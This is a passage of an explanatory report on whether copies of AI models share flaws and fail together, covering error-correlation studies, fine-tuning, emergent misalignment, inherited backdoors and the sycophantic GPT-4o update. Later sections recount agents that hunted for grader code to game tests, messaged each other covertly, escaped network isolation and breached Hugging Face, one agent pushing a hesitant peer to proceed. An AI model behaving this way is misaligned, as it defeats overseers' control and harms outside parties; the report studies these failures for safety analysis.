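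Other requests, such as for a joke or a title, have no right answer, so researchers compare models' answers with one another. *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, found that different models' answers to such requests were substantially alike in meaning. The same year, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett found that models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's answers did.

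It would be useful to know whether models that write alike also fail alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* tests this with 38 models, including GPT-5.6. The researchers collected about 50 answers from each model to each of 100 prompts from the Hivemind study, and measured how much two models' texts had in common by compressing them. A compression program saves space by finding patterns that repeat. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed length of text *x*, and *xy* is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

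[*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

The distance between two texts is close to zero if the second adds almost nothing new, and close to one if they share no patterns that the program can use. Two texts can also seem close just because they use the same characters in similar proportions. So the researchers scrambled the order of the characters, measured the distance again, and removed the part of the original distance that the scrambled texts could account for.

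The same models then answered questions from ten unrelated tests. Pairs that were further apart in their writing shared fewer wrong answers on all ten, after allowing for accuracy and for similarity in meaning. The average rank correlation was −0.216, a modest relationship. The score for shared wrong answers beyond chance was 0.167 in the group of pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.086 in the least alike group. Similarity in meaning made practically no difference, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two ends. A buyer who chose a backup model because a few of its sample answers said different things would therefore learn little about whether the two models fail together. The compression measure might be more useful, but nobody has yet shown that choosing models with it makes a real system more reliable.

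### How much agreement should anyone expect?

"More alike than chance" depends on what chance would produce, and Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that earlier studies set this baseline too simply. Their main concern is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose that two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their errors had nothing to do with each other, both would be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the questions. Now suppose that half the questions are easy, and each model gets 95% of them right, while the other half are hard, and each gets 45% right. Within each half, their errors are still independent. Both are wrong on

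½ × 0.05² + ½ × 0.55² ≈ 0.15

or 15% of the questions. The two models fail together about 70% more often than the simple baseline predicts, and the only thing they have in common is the exam.

A similar effect can raise error agreement. Exam writers try to include wrong answers that look right. If three quarters of the mistakes on a question go to one tempting option, and the rest divide equally between the other two wrong options, then two unrelated models that are both wrong will agree with probability 0.75² + 2 × 0.125², or 0.59. Kim and colleagues found almost exactly this average on HELM. They had acknowledged that their measure ignored such differences between questions. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both papers.

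Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method that psychologists use to design exams, called item response theory. It estimates the probability that model *j* is correct on item *i* as

Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

Here *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy the item is, and *a*ᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. The researchers treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method allows for tempting wrong answers as well as hard questions. They then looked for agreement that the formula could not explain. Much of the apparent similarity disappeared, and what remained was slightly negative for some pairs.

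This doesn't prove that the models were independent, because the method estimates which questions are hard from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they hardly seemed alike, because a question that all of them missed counted as a hard one. As the researchers added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right, the similarity among OpenAI's models reappeared. Likewise, if every insurer's copy refuses valid claims for water that came up through the drains, an analyst who sees only those copies will conclude that drain claims are difficult.

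Making the baseline more elaborate doesn't solve this. Jo and colleagues prove that a baseline with enough hidden factors can explain any pattern of agreement while treating the models as independent. Someone therefore has to choose which causes of agreement to count and which to set aside, and they recommend reporting results under several reasonable baselines. On the HELM leaderboard, they can't tell whether the models are nearly independent or so alike that the similarity can't be detected in the data. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they conclude that some of the similarity is real, because the models cluster more by developer than by skill in particular subjects.

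The compression study partly addresses the objection. Its baseline accounts for how often the other 36 models choose each wrong answer. But it calculates the chance that both models in a pair are wrong from their overall error rates, as in the 9% above, so hard questions could still inflate its scores. The difference in scores between pairs that write alike and pairs that don't is probably more reliable than the scores, because all the pairs answered the same questions.

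When an institution chooses a backup, whether the backup makes the same mistakes matters more than why it makes them. In the example with easy and hard questions, both models are wrong on 15% of the questions, so a firm that had planned for 9% would have underestimated the risk. The cause matters when the firm decides how to respond. If a claim is hard for models but not for an experienced human adjuster, the firm should send it to the adjuster. If it is hard for everybody, the shared model isn't the cause, and a different one would probably not help. A firm could find out which by giving the same difficult claims to its model, a rival's model and several adjusters, and counting how often each combination fails together. It can't get this information from a leaderboard, which includes neither the firm's claims nor its staff.

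### Shared mistakes and shared objectives

All these studies measure shared mistakes or similar writing, not whether models have the same objective. Two models might both give the wrong date for a treaty because they learned from the same faulty web pages, yet pursue different objectives when they write to a customer. In that case, measuring how often they make the same mistakes would exaggerate the danger of a shared flawed objective.

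Models with low error agreement could also share a flawed objective. A multiple-choice exam would not reveal that the insurers' model discourages appeals. Two companies might train their models separately, on different data, but if both rewarded their models for drawing few complaints, both models could learn to discourage complaints. Spiro suggests that training on human feedback may push different companies' models towards the same idea of a helpful answer, and that this could be one reason for the correlated forecasts, but he didn't test it. Similarity scores also don't show whether a derivative keeps the objective of the model it came from.

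A direct test would need situations in which the proxy and the real goal lead to different behaviour. Researchers could take claims that experts agree an insurer wrongly refused, have models from several companies write the refusal letters, and ask volunteers who read them whether they would appeal. If every company's letters discouraged about the same share of readers from appealing, switching suppliers would not protect claimants, even if the models had scored very differently on HELM.

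## Does a flaw survive when each institution adapts the model?

Few institutions use a model exactly as its developer supplies it. An insurer might give it standing instructions, connect it to policy documents, train it further on old claims and put software rules around it. Even if 1,000 insurers each did this in their own way, they could still share the flaw they started with. Some of these changes don't change the model's weights, and the ones that do can make things worse.

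### What each change does

Instructions are text that the model receives with every request. They don't change its weights, so the insurer is still running a copy of the same model. If the insurer tells the model to mention the right of appeal in the first paragraph of every refusal, it will probably comply. But if the model has learned to talk people out of appealing, it can still do that later in the refusal.

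Private data usually reaches the model the same way, through a program that looks up the claimant's policy and adds it to the request. This may help the model judge claims, but nothing in the data would make the model write different letters. With the discouraging letters, only one in ten wrongly refused claimants appeals. If better documents reduced each insurer's wrong refusals from 200 a year to 150, 135 people would still go without their money, compared with 100 when staff wrote the letters. Each insurer would have to cut wrong refusals to 111 to bring that number back to 100.

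Fine-tuning does change the weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) warns against picturing it as a detachable filter over a neutral core, because it alters the same numbers that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Cheaper methods alter them in a restricted way. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the original table of weights *W*₀ stays fixed, and training produces a correction to add to it:

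*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

*B* is a tall, thin table with *r* columns, *A* is a short, wide one with *r* rows, and *α* sets the size of the correction. If *W*₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, while *B* and *A* with a rank *r* of 8 together contain only 64,000. Whether fine-tuning removes the insurers' flaw probably depends mostly on the data. Training the model on letters that staff wrote before it arrived might teach it to write as they did, but training it only on past decisions gives it no examples of a better letter.

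An institution can add rules outside the model, in ordinary software. For example, an insurer could print a fixed notice about appeals at the top of every letter, whatever the model writes underneath. This may be the most dependable remedy for a flaw that somebody has already noticed, but it doesn't change the model's objective. In a telephone call that the rule doesn't cover, the model could still discourage claimants from appealing.

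### Hubinger and Shah

In 2020 two AI safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, disagreed about how much adaptation would matter. Hubinger expected training the first advanced AI system to cost far more than running it, so most organisations would adapt an existing system instead of building one. He expected the rest to copy a training method that had already worked, because a failed training run would be very expensive.

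He then argued that adapting a sufficiently general system mostly specifies which task it should do. The system is either trying to do the tasks people give it or pursuing some proxy, and adapting it to process insurance claims doesn't change which. He therefore expected deployed systems' objectives to be about equally aligned with their developers' intentions.

Shah agreed that the systems would share their underlying algorithms, but not that this would give them the same alignment. He expected alignment to depend heavily on fine-tuning, which would differ between uses, and noted that people were already fine-tuning GPT-3 for different tasks. He thought the systems might still end up similarly aligned because people would work to make all of them safe.

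Shah and Hubinger's disagreement became clearer when Shah asked whether the argument applied to GPT-3. Hubinger said, with considerable uncertainty, that he had in mind a fairly coherent "mesa-optimizer", a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. Such a model might treat each new task as another way to pursue the same goal, whereas a model closer to a bundle of habits could lose one habit and keep the others. Experiments on existing models are therefore a fairer test of Shah's claim than of Hubinger's.

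### The same people, failed twice

An early experiment asked whether models adapted from one foundation model let down the same people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured this with a ratio:

*H* = (share of people whom every model fails) / (product of the models' failure rates)

*H* is 1 if the models fail independently, and 3 if two models that each fail 10% of people both fail the same 3%.

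For images, the researchers used photographs of celebrities to train one model to detect earrings and another to detect necklaces. They either trained both models from scratch, fine-tuned both from a foundation model called CLIP, or trained a small classifier on top of CLIP for each task without changing CLIP's weights (probing). *H* was highest for the models trained from scratch, followed by probing and then fine-tuning, although the researchers had expected more sharing to bring more shared failures. They suspected that the models trained from scratch had picked up quirks of the photo collection, which CLIP's much broader training helped the others to avoid.

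The text experiments used a model called RoBERTa, adapted to four tasks that included sorting film reviews and detecting hate speech. Probing produced the most homogeneous results. Full fine-tuning and a method called BitFit produced about equally homogeneous results, although BitFit leaves 99.92% of the weights unchanged. The share of weights that an institution changes is therefore a poor predictor of how much shared failure remains.

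These results fit Shah's view that the details of adaptation matter. But the models were small by current standards, the text tasks allowed comparisons only between groups, not individuals, and the failures were misclassifications, which are weak evidence about a model's objective. In separate tests on credit and census records, models trained on the same records usually failed the same people more often than models trained on different records from the same source. Insurers that all fine-tuned on the same purchased claims might therefore lose some of the variety they hoped to gain.

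### Tendencies that outlast fine-tuning

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran a cleaner comparison using two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned one version of each model on its own data and another on the other model's data, repeating the training with three random seeds. They then tested for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. Models that shared a pre-trained base had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared only fine-tuning data. The same was true of versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had fine-tuned. This gives some support to Hubinger, though the study covers only four base models and tests biases in judgement, which are not quite the same as objectives.

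*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing objectives. It compared models with 6.9 billion weights that differed only in what their pre-training text said about AI. For one model, about 1% of the text was invented documents in which AI systems behaved well under temptation. The researchers asked each model to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as an action that would help an AI avoid being shut down. Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the model with the extra documents 9%. Both then went through identical post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, they chose the misaligned action 34% and 9% of the time, respectively.

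So a difference from pre-training survived a great deal of later training, probably far more than an insurer would do. However, the tendency that survived best was a good one. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may partly reflect having no clear tendency. Another model, trained on extra stories of AI behaving badly, chose the misaligned action 51% of the time before post-training, but less often than the ordinary model after it. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

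Hidden faults can also carry over. According to *Inherited Weights* (2026), a derivative can inherit memorised private data, the effects of poisoned training text, and backdoors (secret triggers for bad behaviour) from its base, whatever name its seller gives it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites a finding that hostile prompts designed for a base model work better on its derivatives than those designed for unrelated models. An institution may not know which base its model has, since model-sharing sites don't require uploaders to name it and cannot check what they say.

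### Giving way as often, but in different cases

A model can keep a tendency while the cases in which it appears change. Huang and Cai (2026) studied this in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* by testing 741 checkpoints saved during the training of 30 open models. Sycophancy here means giving way to a user who offers an opinion but no evidence. In one item, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and the model must judge whether this was wrong or acceptable. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the researchers measured how much more often the model switched its verdict after disagreement than after the neutral remark.

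In most of the models, the tendency to switch after disagreement was present before post-training. In OLMo-3 7B, disagreement at first raised the chance of a switch by 24 percentage points. The effect rose to 59 points within 2,000 training steps when the developers added instruction-style text late in pre-training. Post-training typically changed the effect by only about 11 points, increasing it in some models and decreasing it in others.

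Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions a finished model would give way on under pressure, after accounting for the verdicts it abandoned without pressure. For Tülu-3 8B, using the version saved just after training on pairs of better and worse answers as a predictor removed 85% of the remaining prediction error. Using a sibling model trained differently from the same base removed only 19%. Using the base model never removed more than 15% for the six finished models in this comparison, but the base often predicted much more for models that went straight from it to reinforcement learning.

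Whether adapted models fail in the same cases could matter a lot when one serves as a backup for another. Suppose two derivatives each comply in 20% of cases when a claims manager pressures them to refuse claims. Both fail 20% of the time if they fail in the same cases, but only 4% of the time if their failures are independent.

The sibling models went through separate post-training, which is much more than most institutions would do. If two insurers fine-tune the same finished chatbot, their models share its post-training as well as its base, so they start out weak on the same cases. Training each model on a few thousand claims letters might not make them very different.

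### Narrow training with broad effects

The most striking support for Shah's view is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming answers that contained security holes. Some of the model's answers to questions about other things then expressed a wish to harm people or take power. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards, but 6% on the 48 they had chosen in advance.

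Training on flawed data in subjects other than code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including law, health and personal finance, and all eight had this effect. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank to somebody who needed money quickly. With health advice, the effect appeared even when only a quarter of the training answers were wrong. An insurer that fine-tuned a model on its old decisions might not know how many of them were bad.

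Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both very large. Three others showed it in one of two training runs. The effect also appeared late in training, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. But an institution has to test for misalignment during training to know when to stop, and an insurer would more likely test how well the model handles claims.

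Even good training data can cause misalignment. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own setting, but the models carried the behaviour into settings where it was wrong. On questions about gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. A model trained on an insurer's letters to opposing lawyers might likewise refuse to concede anything when it writes to a widow.

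Flaws introduced by adaptation need not be shared. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares 121 derivatives of one model and 92 of another with their originals. Some derivatives became more misaligned and others less, by amounts that varied with the model and the type of behaviour. Adaptation may therefore make one insurer's model more misaligned without doing the same to a competitor's.

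These failures may have a common cause, though. Wang and colleagues found that one internal pattern, which they call a "toxic persona", had become more active in all the misaligned versions of GPT-4o they examined. They think the model probably learned such personas in pre-training and that bad examples strengthened them. If so, every adapted copy inherits the weakness, and each institution's data determines whether it affects the model's behavior.

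### Removing a flaw with 120 examples

The best evidence that fine-tuning can remove a flaw also comes from emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training it instead on unrelated examples of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%, but that version remained more likely to write insecure code. Someone who tested it only for misaligned answers would have thought the repair more complete than it was.

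Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove. They found that an internal version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had built without the usual safety training, sometimes recommended suicide to users who hadn't mentioned it. This behavior had been unknown, and fine-tuning the model on harmless text written by people made it more frequent.

### Traits that pass through numbers

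Institutions often fine-tune on text that another model wrote, which can introduce a flaw that nobody would spot by reading the text. Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it write lists of numbers, discarding any list that contained anything else. They then trained a student model with the same base on the remaining lists. The student became more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal.

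Subliminal learning seems fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on the rank of the LoRA correction. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. But Cloud and colleagues had also found it in GPT-4o using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI doesn't disclose.

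Whether a flaw appears can depend on the model's standing instructions. Nief and colleagues trained a student model to prefer wolves under instructions that identified it as ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under those instructions, but in only 0.9% when the instructions identified it as Qwen. Two institutions with identical weights could therefore see very different behaviour, and the one that saw nothing wrong might later bring out the flaw by rewording its instructions.

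### How much protection adaptation gives

Fine-tuning has removed some narrow flaws introduced by earlier fine-tuning, at least when somebody has found the flaw and has correct examples to train on. It has left many broad tendencies from pre-training in place, including biases of judgement and a readiness to give way, although separate post-training can change when a model gives way. Fine-tuning can also add new flaws, which may differ between institutions. Shah was right that fine-tuning can change alignment a great deal. Hubinger's claim about systems with a coherent goal of their own remains untested, since none of these experiments clearly involved such a system.

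It is harder to predict whether the insurers' flaw would survive. It came from the developer's reward rather than from pre-training, so it might be easier to remove than a bias the model learned from the whole internet. But the insurers don't know about the flaw, so probably only those that happened to train on good letters would remove it. If 300 of the 1,000 did, the number of extra people going without their money would fall from 80,000 a year to 56,000.

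The 300 would also make the flaw easier to see. Each would have about 100 appeals a year, compared with about 20 at each of the other 700, and a regulator who compared the two groups might ask why. The regulator might also conclude that the 300 were treating their customers badly and tell them to copy the others.

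## What makes copies fail at the same time?

A flaw that every copy shares causes failures at the same time when the conditions that trigger it reach many copies at once. Suppose the insurers' model wrongly refuses claims for water that came up through the drains, and local storms bring such claims to a different ten of the 1,000 insurers each week. If it takes a week to notice the bad refusals and the developer needs another three to repair the model, the model will have failed at about 40 insurers by then. The other 960 will get the repair before they need it. If one large storm brings drain claims to all 1,000 in the same week, the repair will come too late for all of them.

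The model is equally flawed in both cases, and only the timing differs. Write *N* for the number of copies, *T* for the time a trigger takes to reach all of them, *D* for the time somebody takes to notice the first failure, and *R* for the time the developer then needs to repair every copy. If the trigger spreads at a steady pace,

copies that fail before the repair ≈ *N* × (*D* + *R*) / *T*

up to a maximum of *N*. The time for repair can therefore run out because *T* is short, when something brings the trigger to all the copies together, or because *D* is long, when nobody recognises the failure.

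### An update for everyone

When institutions run a model on its developer's servers, the developer can replace it for all of them within a day or two, so a flaw in the new version can reach them all at about the same time. Ordinary software carries the same risk. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world.

OpenAI did something similar with an AI model in April 2025, when it released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's users over two days, 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement about the fault, *Sycophancy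 in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are a reasonable proxy for quality because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update also changed the model's memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

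Changes that are harmless separately can together make training favour flattery, as an example with invented numbers shows. A user asks about putting his savings into a bad business idea. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has 20% of the total weight, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. Two changes then each shift another 10 percentage points of weight to approval. With either change alone, the frank answer still wins by 0.71 to 0.69, but with both, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

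OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. The only warning came from some of the expert testers who talk to a new model before launch to get a feel for it. They thought this one behaved slightly oddly. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the test results and user reactions were good, and later called that the wrong decision.

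The A/B test was probably the check most likely to mislead. OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn good ratings. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a description of sycophantic models as "tailoring responses to exploit quirks in the human evaluators". A model that does this will score well in the A/B test for the same reason it scores well in training. Hammond and colleagues recommend introducing model updates gradually, so that the first users can expose a fault before it reaches the rest. OpenAI tried the update on a few users first, but their reactions made it look better than it was.

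OpenAI withdrew the flawed version quickly, after about four days of full rollout. By Sunday the company could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could act this quickly because it controlled the model centrally, so the servers that had spread the flaw could also deliver the repair to everyone. If 1,000 institutions had each downloaded the weights, each would have had to replace its own file. It also helped that flattery is easy to notice. People spoke up about it even though they hadn't been looking out for a change, since OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and hadn't announced it.

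The programmer Willison (2025) noted that ChatGPT used its own custom version of GPT-4o, so businesses that had built GPT-4o into their own software may never have received the fault. The episode is therefore good evidence that a flawed proxy can change a model's behaviour for hundreds of millions of people within two days, but weak evidence about many institutions failing together. OpenAI's accounts also include no estimate of how many people were harmed.

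### A new ruling, or a sentence that spreads

A change in the world can make every copy wrong at once, and nobody can phase it in the way a developer can phase in an update. If the country's highest court ruled that water from the drains counts as flood damage, the meaning of every insurer's policies would change that day. A model that kept applying the old reading would immediately be wrong at all 1,000 insurers, even though its weights hadn't changed. Years of good service before the ruling would be poor evidence of how the model would perform afterward, just as the guidance software's record on Ariane 4 was poor evidence of how it would perform on Ariane 5. An insurer could prepare to some extent by testing the model on invented claims under hypothetical rules.

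Some inputs spread from one institution to the next. A claimant might discover that a certain sentence makes the model approve a bad claim, and post that sentence online. If one of 1,000 insurers receives it on the first day and the number doubles daily, 32 will have received it after five days, 512 after nine and all 1,000 after ten. A repair after five days would protect 97% of them and a repair after nine only about half, so a few days' delay does far more harm than it does with scattered storms. Inputs that aren't hostile can also cause shared failures. For example, one piece of market commentary can mislead many AI traders that read it.

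All these triggers come from outside the model. An AI system that deliberately waited for a good moment to act would supply its own.

### Messages between copies

If copies can exchange messages, a discovery by one becomes available to all. Suppose 1,200 copies will each cheat on a test if they find a way to do it, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding one on a given day. If they work alone, an average of 1.2 copies will cheat per day. If they share what they find, there is about a 70% chance (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰) that at least one finds a method, and then all 1,200 can use it. Even with no change in the copies' willingness to cheat, sharing raises the average from 1.2 to about 840.

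Something similar happened at OpenAI in July 2026, in the incident behind Rogero's example of models that coordinated through an internal system. The company was testing how well several models could break into software, and it had relaxed some of the safeguards used in its public products. Each task went to an agent, a running instance of a model with tools for using a computer. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet and meant to keep them apart. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that some agents found they could leave notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. Without direction from any person, they used this service as a message board, got onto the internet, and eventually broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

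OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is in public use.

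The copies shared a flaw that came from training. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents had increasingly looked for ways around their tasks, such as searching for hidden files or the code that graded them. Training had then reinforced this behaviour. The copies also shared a trigger, because they were given tasks they couldn't do. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a task that no model had solved as any other task.

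Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing the task. They could have submitted those answers and received full marks. But they had read a research paper about the test and wrongly concluded that OpenAI's grader would also check how they had got each answer. Most of the attackers seem to have been looking for information about how the grader worked so that they could fool this check.

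### Did they fail together because they were alike?

The agents exchanged messages, so their actions were at least partly coordinated, and a count of 700 doesn't show how many would have done the same thing alone. Some evidence does point to a shared disposition. The agent that started the main message board didn't know that agents had set up another one about five hours earlier. Wijk and colleagues also looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. They found an interest in the grader in 97 cases and an assignment from another agent in only 25. These figures are rough, because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, classified the reasoning, and the researchers had no time to check the results carefully.

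Messages between agents also mattered. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved in the attack before one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems. The share then climbed rapidly to over 90%. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it had no permission to run code on an outside company's system. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The readiness to cooperate may have been a shared flaw too. OpenAI trains its models to work together on some tasks, and it believes the unauthorised messages began when agents carried this behaviour over to tasks they were supposed to do alone.

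Most of the 500 agents that used the board but didn't join the attack probably never had the chance to join, so they are weak evidence that copies of one model vary much. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of those joined. At most 53 of them stayed out, so the great majority of the 500 had presumably stopped running before the attack or arrived too late. One agent avoided the attack because it judged the activity malicious. Many others noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, or asked whether it was ethical, but very few changed course as a result.

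OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Even if there were only 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of the total. Many of the others had tasks they could solve, and OpenAI says that agents with an unusually large allowance for reasoning drove the incident. So whether a copy joined the attack seems to have depended heavily on its circumstances. Nearly all the copies that were in similar circumstances and could read one another's messages behaved alike.

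This flaw also surfaced early enough for OpenAI to repair it, but an early failure helps only if the people who see it tell the people who can stop the other copies. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, during training, and later that month an internal team saw such messages, as well as forbidden internet access. In early July, heavy use by agents knocked out the software service. The people who handled that outage didn't know how significant the messages were, and they rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board. Agents were leaving one another messages again within a day of the tests resuming, because erasing the notes hadn't changed the weights. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, ten weeks after the first note. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the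 company missed or failed to act on.

In both of OpenAI's cases, many copies had the same fault, and it spread within hours or days. Neither case involved copies at many separate institutions failing at once by pursuing the same flawed objective and causing serious harm. The sycophantic update affected one company's product, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were all running in one company's tests. It is also unclear how many other models have the flaw behind the Hugging Face attack. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, which would help show where else to look. That question was outside the scope that Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI.

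### Harm that starts on the first day

The lack of a recorded case is less reassuring than it sounds, because some failures would leave no record. No storm, update or message has to trigger the harm from the insurers' discouraging letters. It starts the day an insurer installs the model and continues at a constant rate, so the total depends on *D*, the time until somebody notices. The letters leave 80,000 more people a year without money they are owed, so if nobody noticed for five years, the total would be 400,000. A conspicuous fault that harmed people ten times as fast would affect fewer than 9,000 if the developer withdrew the model after four days.

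Introducing the model at only half of the insurers would give a regulator a comparison group, but comparing appeals would make the flawed model look better than the staff it replaced. Roughly the same thing happened at OpenAI, where the faulty version did better in an A/B test with a proper comparison group. Checking the refusals wouldn't reveal the problem either, because both groups wrongly refuse 200 claims a year.

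The regulator would have to find people whose claims had been wrongly refused and ask whether they were ever paid. Out of 50 such people at insurers where staff still wrote the letters, about 25 would have been paid, compared with about five out of 50 at insurers that used the model. The difference would be easy to see, but only while some insurers still wrote their own letters or had good enough records from when they did.

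## Can AI checkers catch a flaw they may share?

An institution has good reason to check its model's work, because a flaw can do more harm the longer it goes unnoticed. Paying people to read every decision would cancel much of the saving from using AI, but a second AI model can read them all quickly and cheaply. AI developers also use models to grade other models' answers in testing and training. But if both models have the same blind spot, the checker approves the mistake, and the institution becomes more confident in a wrong decision than it would have been without a check.

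### Twenty-seven programmers, one specification

Software engineers faced this problem with human programmers long before AI models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version and accepts the majority answer. The method was based on the assumption that programs written separately would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two US universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to check simulated radar readings against 15 conditions, such as whether some points would fit inside a circle of a given size, and then decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same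 specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

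About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared faults Knight and Leveson analysed all occurred in programs from both universities. In one case, students had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, and the students largely agreed on which parts were difficult.

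Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccuracy. The original paper had concluded that a system of several versions might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that the method was useless.

### The same test for AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents that write software. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five agent systems, and asked each model for one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests. The researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million more tests.

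This time 27 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, when about 115 such tests would be expected if they had failed independently. Using a different company's agent helped surprisingly little. Among pairs of flawed programs from the same agent system, 34 out of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 87 out of 158 (55%) among pairs from different systems.

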